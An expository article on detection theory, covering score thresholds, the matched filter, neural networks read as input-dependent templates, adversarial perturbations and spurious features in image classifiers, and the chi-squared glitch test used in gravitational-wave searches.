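# Detection theory and the exploitability of learned feature detectors

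## How a detector decides, and in what sense a neural network is one

Detection theory is the branch of statistics and engineering that deals with yes-or-no questions about noisy data, such as whether a radar return contains an aircraft, a scan shows a tumor, or a recording contains a gravitational wave. Its statistical core dates from 1933, when Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published their theory of hypothesis tests. Radar and radio engineers developed much of the rest in the 1940s and 1950s.

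A neural network is a program whose numerical settings, called weights, are learned from examples instead of set by a programmer. Much of what it does is also detection, in that it scores inputs for the presence of some pattern. Anything that produces such a score is a feature detector. An image classifier scores photographs for dogs, and a single unit inside it may score them for edges or fur. Researchers also train probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to score a conversation for signs of a dangerous request.

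Learned detectors fail in two well-studied ways. Someone can make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for people to notice, and classifiers often rely on cues that match the right answer only in the training data. Radar engineers have long dealt with jammers and with echoes from the wrong objects, which raises the question of whether their theory explains these failures or only provides terms for describing them. This section starts with a detector that nobody is attacking.

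### Score, threshold and two kinds of error

In *Hypothesis Testing*, a chapter of their MIT lecture notes, Oppenheim and Verghese (2010) use the example of a radar station that sends out a pulse and processes what comes back into a single number r, the score. If no aircraft is present, r is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If an aircraft is present, its echo adds a constant s to the noise, so r has mean s. The operator picks a threshold and declares an aircraft whenever r exceeds it.

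A false alarm occurs when the operator declares an aircraft in an empty sky, and a miss occurs when the operator overlooks a real one. The false-alarm rate is the share of empty-sky returns that score above the threshold, and the detection rate is the share of aircraft returns that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Moving it does not change the distance between the two bell curves. Detection theorists call this distance the separation, measure it in standard deviations of the noise, and write it as d′ ("d-prime"). In the radar example, d′ equals s.

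The right threshold depends on what the operator knows. The basic tool for choosing it is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability density of the observed score if an aircraft is present, divided by its density if none is. An operator who knows how often aircraft appear makes the fewest errors overall by declaring an aircraft whenever this ratio exceeds P(no aircraft)/P(aircraft). If the two cases are equally common, the threshold is s/2, halfway between the curves.

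Often nobody knows those frequencies. The Neyman–Pearson rule does not need them. It fixes the highest tolerable false-alarm rate and maximizes the detection rate within that limit. The solution is again a threshold on the likelihood ratio, as a swapping argument shows. Suppose some set of scores triggers the alarm, and we replace a sliver of it with a sliver from outside that produces exactly as many false alarms. If the new sliver has a higher likelihood ratio, the detection rate rises without adding false alarms, so the original set was not the best one. Therefore, no score outside the best set has a higher ratio than any score inside it. For Gaussian noise the ratio is exp(sr − s²/2), which grows with r whenever s is positive, so a threshold on the ratio is equivalent to a threshold on r.

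The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. If the noise is Gaussian with the same spread whether or not the signal is present, d′ determines the whole curve. A false-alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the noise mean, and the detection rate is then 37% at a d′ of 2, 75% at 3 and 95% at 4.

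Even the last of these figures can make a detector look better than it is, because the false-alarm rate is a share of the empty-sky returns, not of the alarms. If one return in a thousand contains an aircraft, then 100,000 returns contain 100 aircraft. A detector with a d′ of 4 finds about 95 of them but also raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in ten is real. Oppenheim and Verghese make the same point about medical tests for rare conditions.

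### The matched filter

A real radar return is a list of samples, just as an image is a list of pixel values, so we can write the input as a vector x = (x₁, …, x_N). A linear detector multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds the results. This score is the inner product w·x, where the template w is the list of weights. The problem is to find the template that best separates the two cases.

Suppose the signal is a known list s, and the noise is white, meaning that it has the same standard deviation σ in every coordinate and no correlation between coordinates. The signal then shifts the mean score by w·s. The noise in the score has standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. So

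d′ = (w·s) / (σ‖w‖).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that w·s can never exceed ‖w‖‖s‖, and that it reaches this limit only when w is a positive multiple of s. Substituting the limit gives

d′ ≤ ‖s‖/σ, with equality when w = c·s for some c > 0.

The best template is a copy of the signal, and engineers call the detector that uses it the matched filter. How well it can do depends only on the signal's length as a vector relative to the noise, not on its shape.

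An example with four coordinates shows the effect. Let s = (4, 2, −2, 1), which has length 5, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 2 in each coordinate.

| Template | d′ | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, −2, 1), the matched filter | 2.50 | 57% |
| (1, 1, −1, 1), signs only | 2.25 | 47% |
| (1, 0, 0, 0), strongest coordinate only | 2.00 | 37% |
| (1, 1, 1, 1), plain sum | 1.25 | 14% |

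The fourth coordinate alone would be nearly useless, since its signal is half the size of its noise. But it still provides some evidence, so the matched filter gives it a small weight.

Oppenheim and Verghese (2010) simulate the gain from a matched filter on a stream of 10,000 bits in heavy noise. When the transmitter sent a pulse for a one and nothing for a zero, a receiver using single samples got 48.1% of the bits wrong, and a matched filter cut that to 37.5%. When the transmitter sent an inverted pulse for a zero, the filter cut the error rate from 46.2% to 24.6%. These error rates imply that the filter multiplied the separation, d′, by about 6.6 in the first scheme and 7.2 in the second. The pulse was flat and lasted 50 seconds, so at one sample a second the theory predicts a factor of √50, or about 7.1.

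Turin (1983), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that the matched filter appeared throughout the theory behind the classified radio work at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in the early 1950s. When it received the signal it was matched to, such a filter would produce a sharp pulse "while virtually ignoring all other inputs such as noise". This describes the filter's response to noise fairly, but is less accurate for inputs that resemble the signal.

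In white Gaussian noise, no detector, linear or nonlinear, beats the matched filter. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson argument, because the likelihood ratio for the whole list x is exp((s·x − ‖s‖²/2)/σ²), which rises with s·x. If the noise is white but not Gaussian, Oppenheim and Verghese note, the matched filter still gives the largest d′ of any linear detector but need not give the fewest errors. If the noise is colored, meaning stronger in some directions than in others or correlated between coordinates, the best template is Σ⁻¹s, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, and the best separation is d′² = sᵀΣ⁻¹s. This template can look quite unlike s. One way to apply it is to whiten the data, rescaling them until the noise is white, and then use the whitened signal as the template for the whitened data.

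With several possible signals, say the echoes of different types of aircraft, the detector needs a bank of templates. In white Gaussian noise the rule with the fewest errors computes, for each candidate signal sᵢ,

x·sᵢ − ‖sᵢ‖²/2 + σ² ln P(sᵢ),

and picks the largest. Each candidate gets an inner product with a template, plus a constant that corrects for the strength of the signal and for how common it is. The last layer of a typical neural classifier has the same form, with one template and one constant, its bias, for each class.

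The guarantee no longer holds when a detector must decide whether any member of a family of signals is present. *Generalized Approach to Matched Filtering using Neural Networks* (Yan, Avagyan and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample with only two signals, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The usual rule correlates the input with both templates and keeps the larger result. The input (0.9, 0.9) scores 0.9 and the input (1, −1) scores 1, so the rule ranks (1, −1) as more likely to contain a signal. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the two signals are equally likely, the likelihood ratio, which averages over the two signals, is 1.49 for (0.9, 0.9) and 0.94 for (1, −1). The rule's ranking is therefore wrong, because (0.9, 0.9) is evidence for a signal and (1, −1) is slight evidence against one.

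The same researchers prove that this rule, a bank of templates followed by a maximum, is a neural network that an engineer can write down without training it. They then trained networks from that starting point, which moved them away from an exact matched filter. On real data from the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO, with synthetic signals added, the trained networks beat the matched filter at false-alarm rates above 0.005%.

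### Convolution is correlation with a learned template

Most networks start from random weights, and nobody hands them templates. The claim that they are matched filters all the same rests largely on the operation that gives convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, their name. Stanković and Mandic (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Demystified*, set it out for a one-dimensional signal. A convolutional unit has a short list of weights, the kernel, and slides it along the input. With three weights, its output at position n is

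y(n) = w(0)x(n) + w(1)x(n+1) + w(2)x(n+2) + b.

At each position, a convolutional layer computes the inner product of its kernel with the stretch of input beneath it, plus a bias b. This operation is strictly a correlation, because a true convolution reverses the kernel before sliding it. The difference matters for any asymmetric pattern. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying CNNs for Images by Matched Filters*, slide an L-shaped template over a noisy black-and-white grid. The correlation peaks at 5 where the L sits, above a threshold of 4, while the true convolution misses the L.

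The rest of the unit also fits this interpretation. After the correlation, most networks apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the bias is −4, the unit outputs zero until the correlation exceeds 4, so the bias acts as a threshold. Max-pooling, which often follows, keeps the strongest response across neighboring positions, much as a radar receiver looks for the peak of its filter's output. If the kernel is as long as the whole input, it fits in only one position, and the unit is then an ordinary neuron of a fully connected network, which Stanković and Mandic therefore treat as a special case. *Widely Linear Matched Filter* (2024) extends the interpretation to networks that use complex numbers.

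This establishes that the unit correlates its input with a template, but whether the template is matched to anything is an empirical question. Li and colleagues ran a small test on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They built a one-layer network with ten kernels, each as large as the image, and set each kernel to the average training image of one digit. If handwriting were a fixed shape plus white noise, these averages would be close to the ideal templates. Without training, the network classified 57% of the test digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Training from these averages raised accuracy to 90%, and training from random weights reached 89%.

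Class averages carry information, but the learned templates work much better. Li and colleagues point to the digit 8, whose average overlaps heavily with the others, and suggest that variation in handwriting violates the assumption of independent noise. The gap may also have a simpler cause. Their rule, as written, picks the largest correlation without subtracting ‖sᵢ‖²/2, which favors digits with more ink. Whatever the cause, the learned kernels are templates, but not matched filters for the average digit.

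### Templates that change with the input

A deep network stacks many such layers, and its final score is far from linear in the input. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, nevertheless find a template in the score. For any given input, each ReLU either passes its value on or blocks it, which amounts to multiplying by 1 or 0. With these multipliers fixed, the network's multiplications and additions reduce to a single linear formula, whose weights are the template for that input.

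A neural network can apply different templates to different inputs. For example, suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and its score is h₁ + 2h₂. At the input (2, 1), both units are active, so the score is (x₁ + x₂) + 2(x₁ − x₂) = 3x₁ − x₂ = 5 and the template is (3, −1). At (1, 2), the second unit is off, so the score is x₁ + x₂ = 3 and the template is (1, 1).

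In general the score for a class is

f(x) = a(x)·x + b(x),

where the template a(x) and the offset b(x) stay constant within a region of input space and change when the input crosses into another. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove this for networks built from fully connected or convolutional layers, ReLUs and similar units, and max- or average-pooling. A layer of D ReLUs can divide its input space into as many as 2^D regions, which for 100 units is about 10³⁰. Nobody has to list them. The template at a given input is the gradient of the score with respect to that input, and the backpropagation algorithm that trains the network can compute it in one pass. For smoother units such as the sigmoid the formula holds only approximately, as the best linear fit near the input.

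The identity implies that if a perturbation δ keeps the input in its region, the score changes by exactly a(x)·δ, as it would for a linear detector with template a(x). Every result about how linear detectors respond to small additions therefore applies to the network within that region.

The proof does not involve training or data, so it gives no reason to think the template is a good one. Even a network with random weights, or one that has memorized random labels, has input-dependent templates. A template is a matched filter in the full sense only if the signal is known, the noise is white, and the template is proportional to the signal. Balestriero and Baraniuk describe their templates as a matched filter bank, optimal for signals in white Gaussian noise, but they also call that noise model "overly simplistic" for most problems, since real images vary in rotation, lighting and what blocks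 the view. They add that matching templates layer by layer is in general a greedy shortcut that may not find the best match overall.

The paper comes closest to an optimality result with an idealized network that can choose any templates for each training image, subject to a limit on their total size. The best template for the correct class is a scaled copy of the image, and the best templates for all the wrong classes are scaled negatives of it. This is a kind of matched filtering, but the templates match individual training examples, so the paper rightly discusses it under memorization. In the paper's measurements on MNIST, a larger network came closer to the predicted pattern than a smaller one.

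Two of their experiments are evidence against explaining a network's decisions by its templates alone. On CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, a convolutional network trained with biases and batch normalization (a rescaling step between layers) classified 80.6% of test images correctly. When they removed the offset b(x), leaving only the templates, accuracy fell to 34.6%. A network trained with neither biases nor batch normalization reached 76.0% on templates alone, so templates can classify most images correctly by themselves, but in the standard design of that time they did not. Adding a penalty that pushed the class templates in the final layer to be perpendicular to one another improved test accuracy on CIFAR10 and its 100-class version, so the templates learned without the penalty were not optimal.

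The identity therefore justifies using linear theory near a given input, but any claim that networks fail because their templates are optimal needs separate evidence.

### Crafted changes and misleading cues

The four-coordinate detector has the template (4, 2, −2, 1). A noise-free echo scores 25, and the halfway threshold is 12.5. If an opponent adds (−1.4, −1.4, 1.4, −1.4) to the echo, the score drops from 25 to 12.4 and the detector misses the aircraft, even though each coordinate changed by less than one standard deviation of the noise. An adversarial perturbation is a change like this one, limited in size and chosen to make the detector err.

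The attack budget limits the size of the opponent's change, and it is commonly stated in one of two ways. An l-infinity budget caps the change in each coordinate, here at 1.4, while an l2 budget caps the total length of the change, here at 2.8. The best attack depends on which measure is used. An opponent limited only by total length can reach the threshold with (−2, −1, 1, −0.5), which has length 2.5 but changes the first coordinate by 2, more than the l-infinity budget allows.

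A spurious feature is one that predicts the label in the training data but not where the detector is used, and it can cause harm even without an opponent. Suppose the engineers learned their template from recordings, and the 1 in the fourth coordinate came from the hum of a generator that ran only on the days when the test aircraft flew. The hum predicts the aircraft in those recordings, and studying them alone could not show that this fails elsewhere. At a site without the generator, a true echo scores 24 instead of 25. At a site where the generator runs day and night, every empty-sky return scores one point higher. The harm is slight because the weight is small, but it would be severe if the hum had been the loudest signal in the recordings.

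If such examples are to explain the failures of real networks, the explanation should make predictions that could turn out wrong. Balestriero and Baraniuk link adversarial attacks to a large Lipschitz constant, the greatest factor by which a network can magnify a difference between two inputs, and they bound it by multiplying the constants of the layers. The same upper bound is compatible with a network that a tiny change fools and with one that withstands much larger changes, so it cannot by itself predict the size of a successful perturbation. An explanation should predict that size from quantities one can measure beforehand, such as the length of the template and the distance to the threshold. It should also predict the perturbation's direction from the data and the task, since anyone with access to the network can read the direction off the gradient without understanding where it came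 from. It should explain why perturbations computed on one network often fool another that shares no weights with it, which a theory about the accidents of a single network would not. Finally, it should predict which proposed defenses help, against which attack budget, and how much they reduce ordinary accuracy.

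## Why a small aligned change outweighs large random noise

A detector that works well in heavy noise can fail under a change far smaller than that noise. A linear detector adds up evidence over many coordinates, and random noise raises some terms of the sum and lowers others, so most of its effect cancels. An opponent who knows the detector's template can push every coordinate in the direction that hurts detection, so the effects all add up.

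### The √d gap

Suppose the input x has d coordinates and the score is w·x. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If the opponent can choose any δ of length L, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change to at most L‖w‖, and the change reaches this maximum when δ points in the same direction as the template w.

Now let δ have the same length but a random direction. Its squared coordinates sum to L², so each is L²/d on average, and the cross terms between coordinates average to zero. The mean squared change in the score is therefore

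E[(w·δ)²] = Σ wᵢ² · L²/d = L²‖w‖²/d,

which makes a typical change L‖w‖/√d. For equal length, the aligned perturbation moves the score √d times as far. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, and its √d is about 388.

Under an l-infinity budget of ε, the opponent moves the score most by changing every coordinate by the full ε, with signs that match the template's weights to raise the score or oppose them to lower it. The score then changes by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. With random signs, the typical change is only ε‖w‖. The ratio of the two, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖, is √d if all weights have the same size and 1 if only one weight is nonzero. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove a version of this result for a family of size measures that includes both the l-infinity and l2 budgets. For a template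 that points in a random direction, their l-infinity ratio approaches 0.8√d, so the gap is nearly as wide as under an l2 budget.

### Ten thousand weak coordinates

We can convert the gap into an error rate for two equally common classes with means μ and −μ in white Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The matched filter uses the template μ and the threshold 0. For an input from the first class, the score has mean ‖μ‖² and standard deviation σ‖μ‖. The error rate is therefore Q(‖μ‖/σ), where Q(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds z.

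Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani (2021), in *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing*, derive what happens under the worst l-infinity attack. The opponent shifts each coordinate by ε against the sign of μ, which lowers the mean score by ε‖μ‖₁ and leaves its noise unchanged. The error rate becomes

Q( (‖μ‖ − ε‖μ‖₁/‖μ‖) / σ ).

At ε = ‖μ‖²/‖μ‖₁, the argument of Q is zero and the matched filter is wrong half the time. With any larger budget, it is wrong more than half the time. For an l2 budget of length L, the same steps give an error rate of Q((‖μ‖ − L)/σ), which reaches one half at L = ‖μ‖.

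Puranik and colleagues show that, in this problem, an opponent who can see the noise in a particular input can do no more damage than one who can't. The noise and the attack enter the score as separate terms, so the same shift is worst for every noise pattern.

Suppose μ is 0.04 noise standard deviations in each of 10,000 coordinates. A detector that used one coordinate would be wrong 48% of the time. For a detector that uses all of them, ‖μ‖ is 0.04 × √10,000 = 4 standard deviations, and the error rate is Q(4), about 3 in 100,000. ‖μ‖₁ is 400, so the critical budget is ‖μ‖²/‖μ‖₁ = 16/400 = 0.04 standard deviations.

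| Shift per coordinate (noise standard deviations) | Error rate, signs against the template | Error rate, random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 0.02 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 0.04 | 50% | 0.003% |
| 0.06 | 97.7% | 0.003% |
| 0.08 | 99.997% | 0.003% |

The shift of 0.04 per coordinate has a total length of 4, while the noise in a typical input has a length of about 100. The opponent can ruin the detector with a change 25 times shorter than the noise it already works despite, because the detector responds only to the part of the noise that lies along its template, and that part has a typical length of 1. A shift with random signs would typically have to be 4 standard deviations per coordinate, a hundred times larger, to move the score as far.

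A better detector would not help in this example, because a shift of 0.04 can move both class means to zero and make the two classes indistinguishable. A shift of 0.08 makes one class look exactly like the other. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) uses the same construction. There, averaging d weak coordinates gives over 99% accuracy once each mean reaches 3/√d, and a shift of twice the mean reduces accuracy to less than 1%. When the coordinates differ in strength, the opponent cannot erase them all with the same shift budget, and detectors designed for the attack, such as the minimax and GLRT rules, can keep working after the matched filter fails.

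The l-infinity result also depends on how evenly the signal is spread across coordinates. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 coordinates carry any signal, with a mean of 0.4 each. Then ‖μ‖ is still 4 and the clean error rate is the same, but ‖μ‖₁ falls to 40 and the critical budget rises to 0.4. A shift of 0.04 per coordinate, which reduced the first detector to guessing, raises this one's error rate only to 0.016%. If a single coordinate carried the whole signal, the critical budget would be 4. Concentrating the signal doesn't help against an opponent with an l2 budget, because the critical length is 4 in all three cases.

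### The linear explanation

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because they behave too linearly, not because they are extremely nonlinear, as researchers had first suspected. If a template has n weights of average magnitude m, shifting each input coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εmn. This change grows with n even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. They compared the effect to "accidental steganography", in which a detector responds to a faint signal that matches its weights rather than to much louder ones. They reasoned that the argument should carry over to neural networks because designers favor units such as ReLUs, which are easy to train because they behave almost linearly.

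The hypothesis led to an attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input, keeps only the signs, and adds ε times those signs to the input. This is the strongest l-infinity attack on a linear detector, but it is the strongest on a deep network only if the network is close to linear over a step of that size.

Goodfellow and colleagues first tried an aligned change on a logistic regression, a linear classifier, that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Changing each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error to 99%. The same change made a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits. On CIFAR10, a change of 0.1 per coordinate, about a fifth of the data's standard deviation, produced 87% errors. GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs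 from the large ImageNet collection, changed its answer after a shift of 0.007, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

In a control experiment, maxout networks trained on digits with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked digits, hardly better than a network trained without noise. Training on attacked digits reduced the error rate to 17.9%. The inequality explains the difference. Random noise almost never points along the template, so training on it does little to change the template.

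Tanay and Griffin (2016) dispute the argument from dimension in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. If weights and pixels keep the same distribution as n grows, the score and the attack's effect on it both grow in proportion to n, so their ratio stays constant. To test this, they enlarged images of the digits 3 and 7 from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took a perturbation of length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

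When every coordinate has the same mean, the formula gives a critical budget equal to that mean, whatever the number of coordinates. If the example above had 100 coordinates instead of 10,000, the critical budget would still be 0.04, but the clean error rate would be 34%. High dimension therefore does not weaken a detector whose coordinates are individually strong, but it does allow a detector to become very accurate by pooling individually weak coordinates, and such a detector has a tiny critical budget. Whether an accurate classifier is fragile depends on how its evidence is spread across coordinates, which can't be determined from the number of pixels or from linearity.

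### How much random noise a classifier tolerates

The formula above assumes Gaussian classes. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, drop that assumption and measure robustness as the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. For a linear classifier with no constant term and two equally common classes, they prove that this distance is at most

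½‖difference between the class means‖ + 2MR,

where R is the error rate and M is the largest length an input can have. An accurate linear classifier therefore cannot be robust when the class means lie close together, however one trains it.

Their illustration uses images that each contain one vertical or horizontal line. A small amount a is added to every pixel in the vertical images and subtracted from every pixel in the horizontal ones. A person would sort the images by the direction of the line. A linear classifier can sort them perfectly by total brightness, but a perturbation of length a√d flips its answer, and the theorem shows that no error-free linear classifier is more robust. For images of 2 by 2 pixels, they also construct a quadratic classifier that detects the direction of the line and withstands perturbations up to a length of 0.71, however small a is. They conclude that classifiers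 are fragile when they are too inflexible for the task, a somewhat different explanation from linearity in high dimension.

A second theorem concerns the longest random perturbation that flips a linear classifier's label at most 1% of the time. Its length is between about 0.31√d and 1.07√d times the distance to the boundary. The line images have 2,500 pixels, so random noise must be at least 15 times as long as the adversarial perturbation to flip the label more often than that. The ratio can also be estimated directly. The component of a random perturbation along the template is nearly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1/√d times the perturbation's length. A Gaussian variable exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the ratio should be close to √d/2.33, or about 21 here.

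The same estimate fits real data. Fawzi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, with every MNIST image scaled to length 1. Adversarial perturbations had an average length of 0.08, while the tolerable random noise had a length of 0.97, a ratio of about 12. For MNIST's 784-pixel images, the estimate gives √784/2.33, or 12.0.

Real opponents may control only part of the input. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, consider an attack that can use only m directions, drawn at random, but is free to choose the worst combination of them. A random m-dimensional subspace captures a share of about m/d of the template's squared length. The template's shadow in the subspace is thus shorter than the template by a factor of √(m/d), and the perturbation must be longer by

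√(d/m).

Setting m = d gives the ordinary adversarial perturbation, and m = 1 gives random noise. An opponent restricted to 1% of the directions needs a perturbation only 10 times as long as an unrestricted opponent does. In the example with 10,000 coordinates, its length is 40, well below the ordinary noise's length of 100.

The law also holds for nonlinear classifiers if the decision boundary is flat enough near the input. Fawzi and colleagues tested it on LeNet, a small convolutional network, and on two larger ones trained on ImageNet, VGG-F and VGG-19. With m between d/100 and d, the average measured length was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. They also built an attack from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and scaled across a photograph. The opponent had about one direction for every 228 coordinates, and the network still misclassified an image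 that looked unchanged.

This is good evidence that boundaries are nearly flat along most directions, although *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found networks considerably less linear along the fast gradient sign direction than along random ones. The law also predicts only a ratio and takes the distance to the boundary as given. For a trained network, nobody has a formula comparable to ‖μ‖ for that distance.

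*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that in a convolutional network with random weights, a single gradient step of length about ‖x‖/√d usually flips the output for a typical input x with d coordinates. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, layers that do not widen too much, and smooth units instead of ReLUs. It shows that the output is at most some constant, that the gradient is at least some constant, and that the gradient barely changes over the distance needed to flip the sign. A random template is almost perpendicular to any given image, so the image itself moves the score no more than noise of the same length would. For an input of 150,528 coordinates, ‖x‖/√d is about 0.26% of the input's length. The theorem does not give the distance for a trained classifier, because training changes the weights.

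### The objection from appearance

If a network's template were a matched filter for its classes in white noise, the perturbation should be recognizable. The shortest attack on the template μ subtracts a multiple of μ, so an attack that turns a 7 into a 3 should look like a faint 3 with a faint 7 removed. Attacks on linear classifiers do look like this. Tanay and Griffin found that templates trained on 3s and 7s resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, although Goodfellow and colleagues had described the sign pattern of their template as not readily recognizable. But the perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet was mostly fine-grained structure with no evident meaning. It was also invisible, whereas the perturbations that fooled linear classifiers on digits were easy to see.

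Tanay and Griffin describe a linear classifier that is not fragile. Their images have random pixels on the left, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained template ignores the left half and weights the right half evenly. To reach the boundary, an opponent must turn the right half gray, and a person would then also be unsure of the class. The formula predicts this, since each class mean lies 0.5 from the boundary in every informative pixel, giving a critical budget of 0.5. The case still refutes the claim that linearity alone produces adversarial examples.

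Deep networks can also yield recognizable perturbations, depending on how engineers train them. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) report that adjusting an image to maximize a standard network's score for another class generally produces a grainy version of the original. The result resembles the target class if the network was trained on attacked images or made robust by averaging its answers over noisy copies of the input. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that the gradients of robust classifiers, unlike those of standard ones, resemble the corrections that diffusion models use to turn noise into pictures. The paper describes the mechanism behind this difference as still unclear.

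Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random pixels and followed the gradient until a CIFAR10 network was 90% confident of a chosen class. For a standard network the results looked like white noise, with equal power at all spatial frequencies, whereas in natural images power falls steeply as frequency rises. This is limited evidence about the template, because the search began with white noise and stopped as soon as the network was confident. If a small change was enough, most of the starting noise would remain. Still, for the most robust networks the same procedure sometimes produced a recognizable horse, dog or deer. Salvatore and colleagues write that there is still no consensus on why adversarial examples exist. They also note that attacks taking many small steps outperform the single-step fast gradient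 sign method, which they consider evidence against the linear explanation.

The inequality holds for any template, including one that looks like static. A strange-looking template can still be the best one, because colored noise can make the best template look quite unlike the signal. The inequality explains why a perturbation along a given template can be so small, but not why ordinary training produces templates in which people see only noise.

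## Why detectors respond to signals they were not built for

A perturbation that points along the template can be tiny and still change the decision. An input that points almost anywhere else can change it too, provided it is large enough. If we scale the template w to length 1, the score of an input x is

w·x = ‖x‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the input and the template. The score is the input's length times its cosine with the template, so the score alone cannot separate a faint, well-matched input from a loud, poorly matched one.

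Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate and the threshold is 5. A true signal of length 8 has a cosine of 1 with the template and scores 8. A glitch is a burst of noise from a fault in the instrument or a disturbance nearby. A glitch of length 100 with a cosine of only 0.1 scores 10, higher than the signal, even though it is almost perpendicular to the template. Raising the threshold above 10 would reject the glitch, but it would also reject the signal.

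The glitch is an off-template signal, an input component that differs from the template but still overlaps with it. The matched filter is optimal when the noise is white and Gaussian, but relying on that assumption also makes it vulnerable to such signals. In white Gaussian noise, the part of the input perpendicular to the template has the same distribution whether or not a signal is present, so the filter can ignore it without losing accuracy. Glitches break this assumption. This glitch has a perpendicular part of length 99.5, while Gaussian noise in an input of 400 coordinates typically has a length of 20. The difference is clear evidence that something is wrong, but the score does not use the perpendicular part.

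### Allen's test for gravitational waves

This problem arises daily in searches for gravitational waves. The usual target is a chirp, a wave whose frequency rises as two stars or black holes spiral into each other. *Convolutional neural networks* (Gebhard, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2019) reports up to several glitches per minute in the detectors. Some come from light scattered in the beam tube. Others, called blips, have a poorly understood origin and resemble the signal from a merger of two medium-sized black holes.

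The standard remedy grew out of work in 1996 with the LIGO observatory's 40-meter prototype. Many of the events that the matched filter found there did not sound like chirps when researchers played them as audio, because the low frequencies did not arrive first. *A χ² time-frequency discriminator for gravitational wave detection* (Allen, 2004) describes the resulting test, which checks what frequencies the filter's score comes from.

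The first step is to divide the frequency range into p bands, chosen so that a true signal would contribute an equal share of its expected score in each. The bands are narrow where the instrument is most sensitive and wide where it is least sensitive. The matched filter then runs separately in each band, which gives partial scores z₁, …, z_p that add up to the full score z. The difference between a partial score and its expected share is Δz_j = z_j − z/p, and the test statistic is

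χ² = p · Σ (Δz_j)².

If the noise has stable statistical properties, χ² averages p − 1. The strength of a well-matched signal does not change this average, because the signal adds the same amount to each z_j as to z/p. Allen works through two events using four bands, so the expected χ² is 3.

| | Simulated chirp | Glitch |
|---|---|---|
| Band 1 | 2.25 | 0.23 |
| Band 2 | 2.44 | 0.84 |
| Band 3 | 1.87 | 5.57 |
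| Band 4 | 2.64 | 2.33 |
| Full score | 9.2 | 8.97 |
| χ² | 1.3 | 68.4 |
| Chance of a χ² at least this high for a chirp in Gaussian noise | 73% | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The full scores are nearly equal, but the glitch gets most of its score from one band.

The test is harder to apply because the template is always slightly wrong. The shape of a chirp depends on the masses of the two objects, which can take any value, but a search can only try a finite bank of templates. Allen proves that a mismatch raises the expected χ² to p − 1 + κz², where z is now the expected score and κ is at most about 2(1 − cos θ). Designers of template banks typically accept a cos θ as low as 0.967, which misses about 10% of the detectable events. Such a mismatch adds at most about 5 to χ² at a score of 9, but can add 165 at a score of 50. A fixed limit on χ² could therefore discard the loudest true signals.

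LIGO's first science run used a limit on χ² that grew with the score z, 40 + 0.15z². Shawhan and Ochsner report in *A New Waveform Consistency Test for Gravitational Wave Inspiral Searches* that some loud false signals passed it. The loudest had a score of 15.9, which set its limit at 78. It came from a saturated photodiode, which disturbed both the score and χ² for several seconds. The search evaluated χ² only at the moment of the event, when it happened to dip below the limit.

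Shawhan and Ochsner proposed a second check, which counts how often the score rises through a set level in the half second before the event. The score never did so more than four times for any of their simulated signals. Rejecting events with more than four crossings removed the 12 loudest candidates. They chose the rule after looking at those same candidates, so its success on them is weak evidence of how it would perform on new kinds of glitch.

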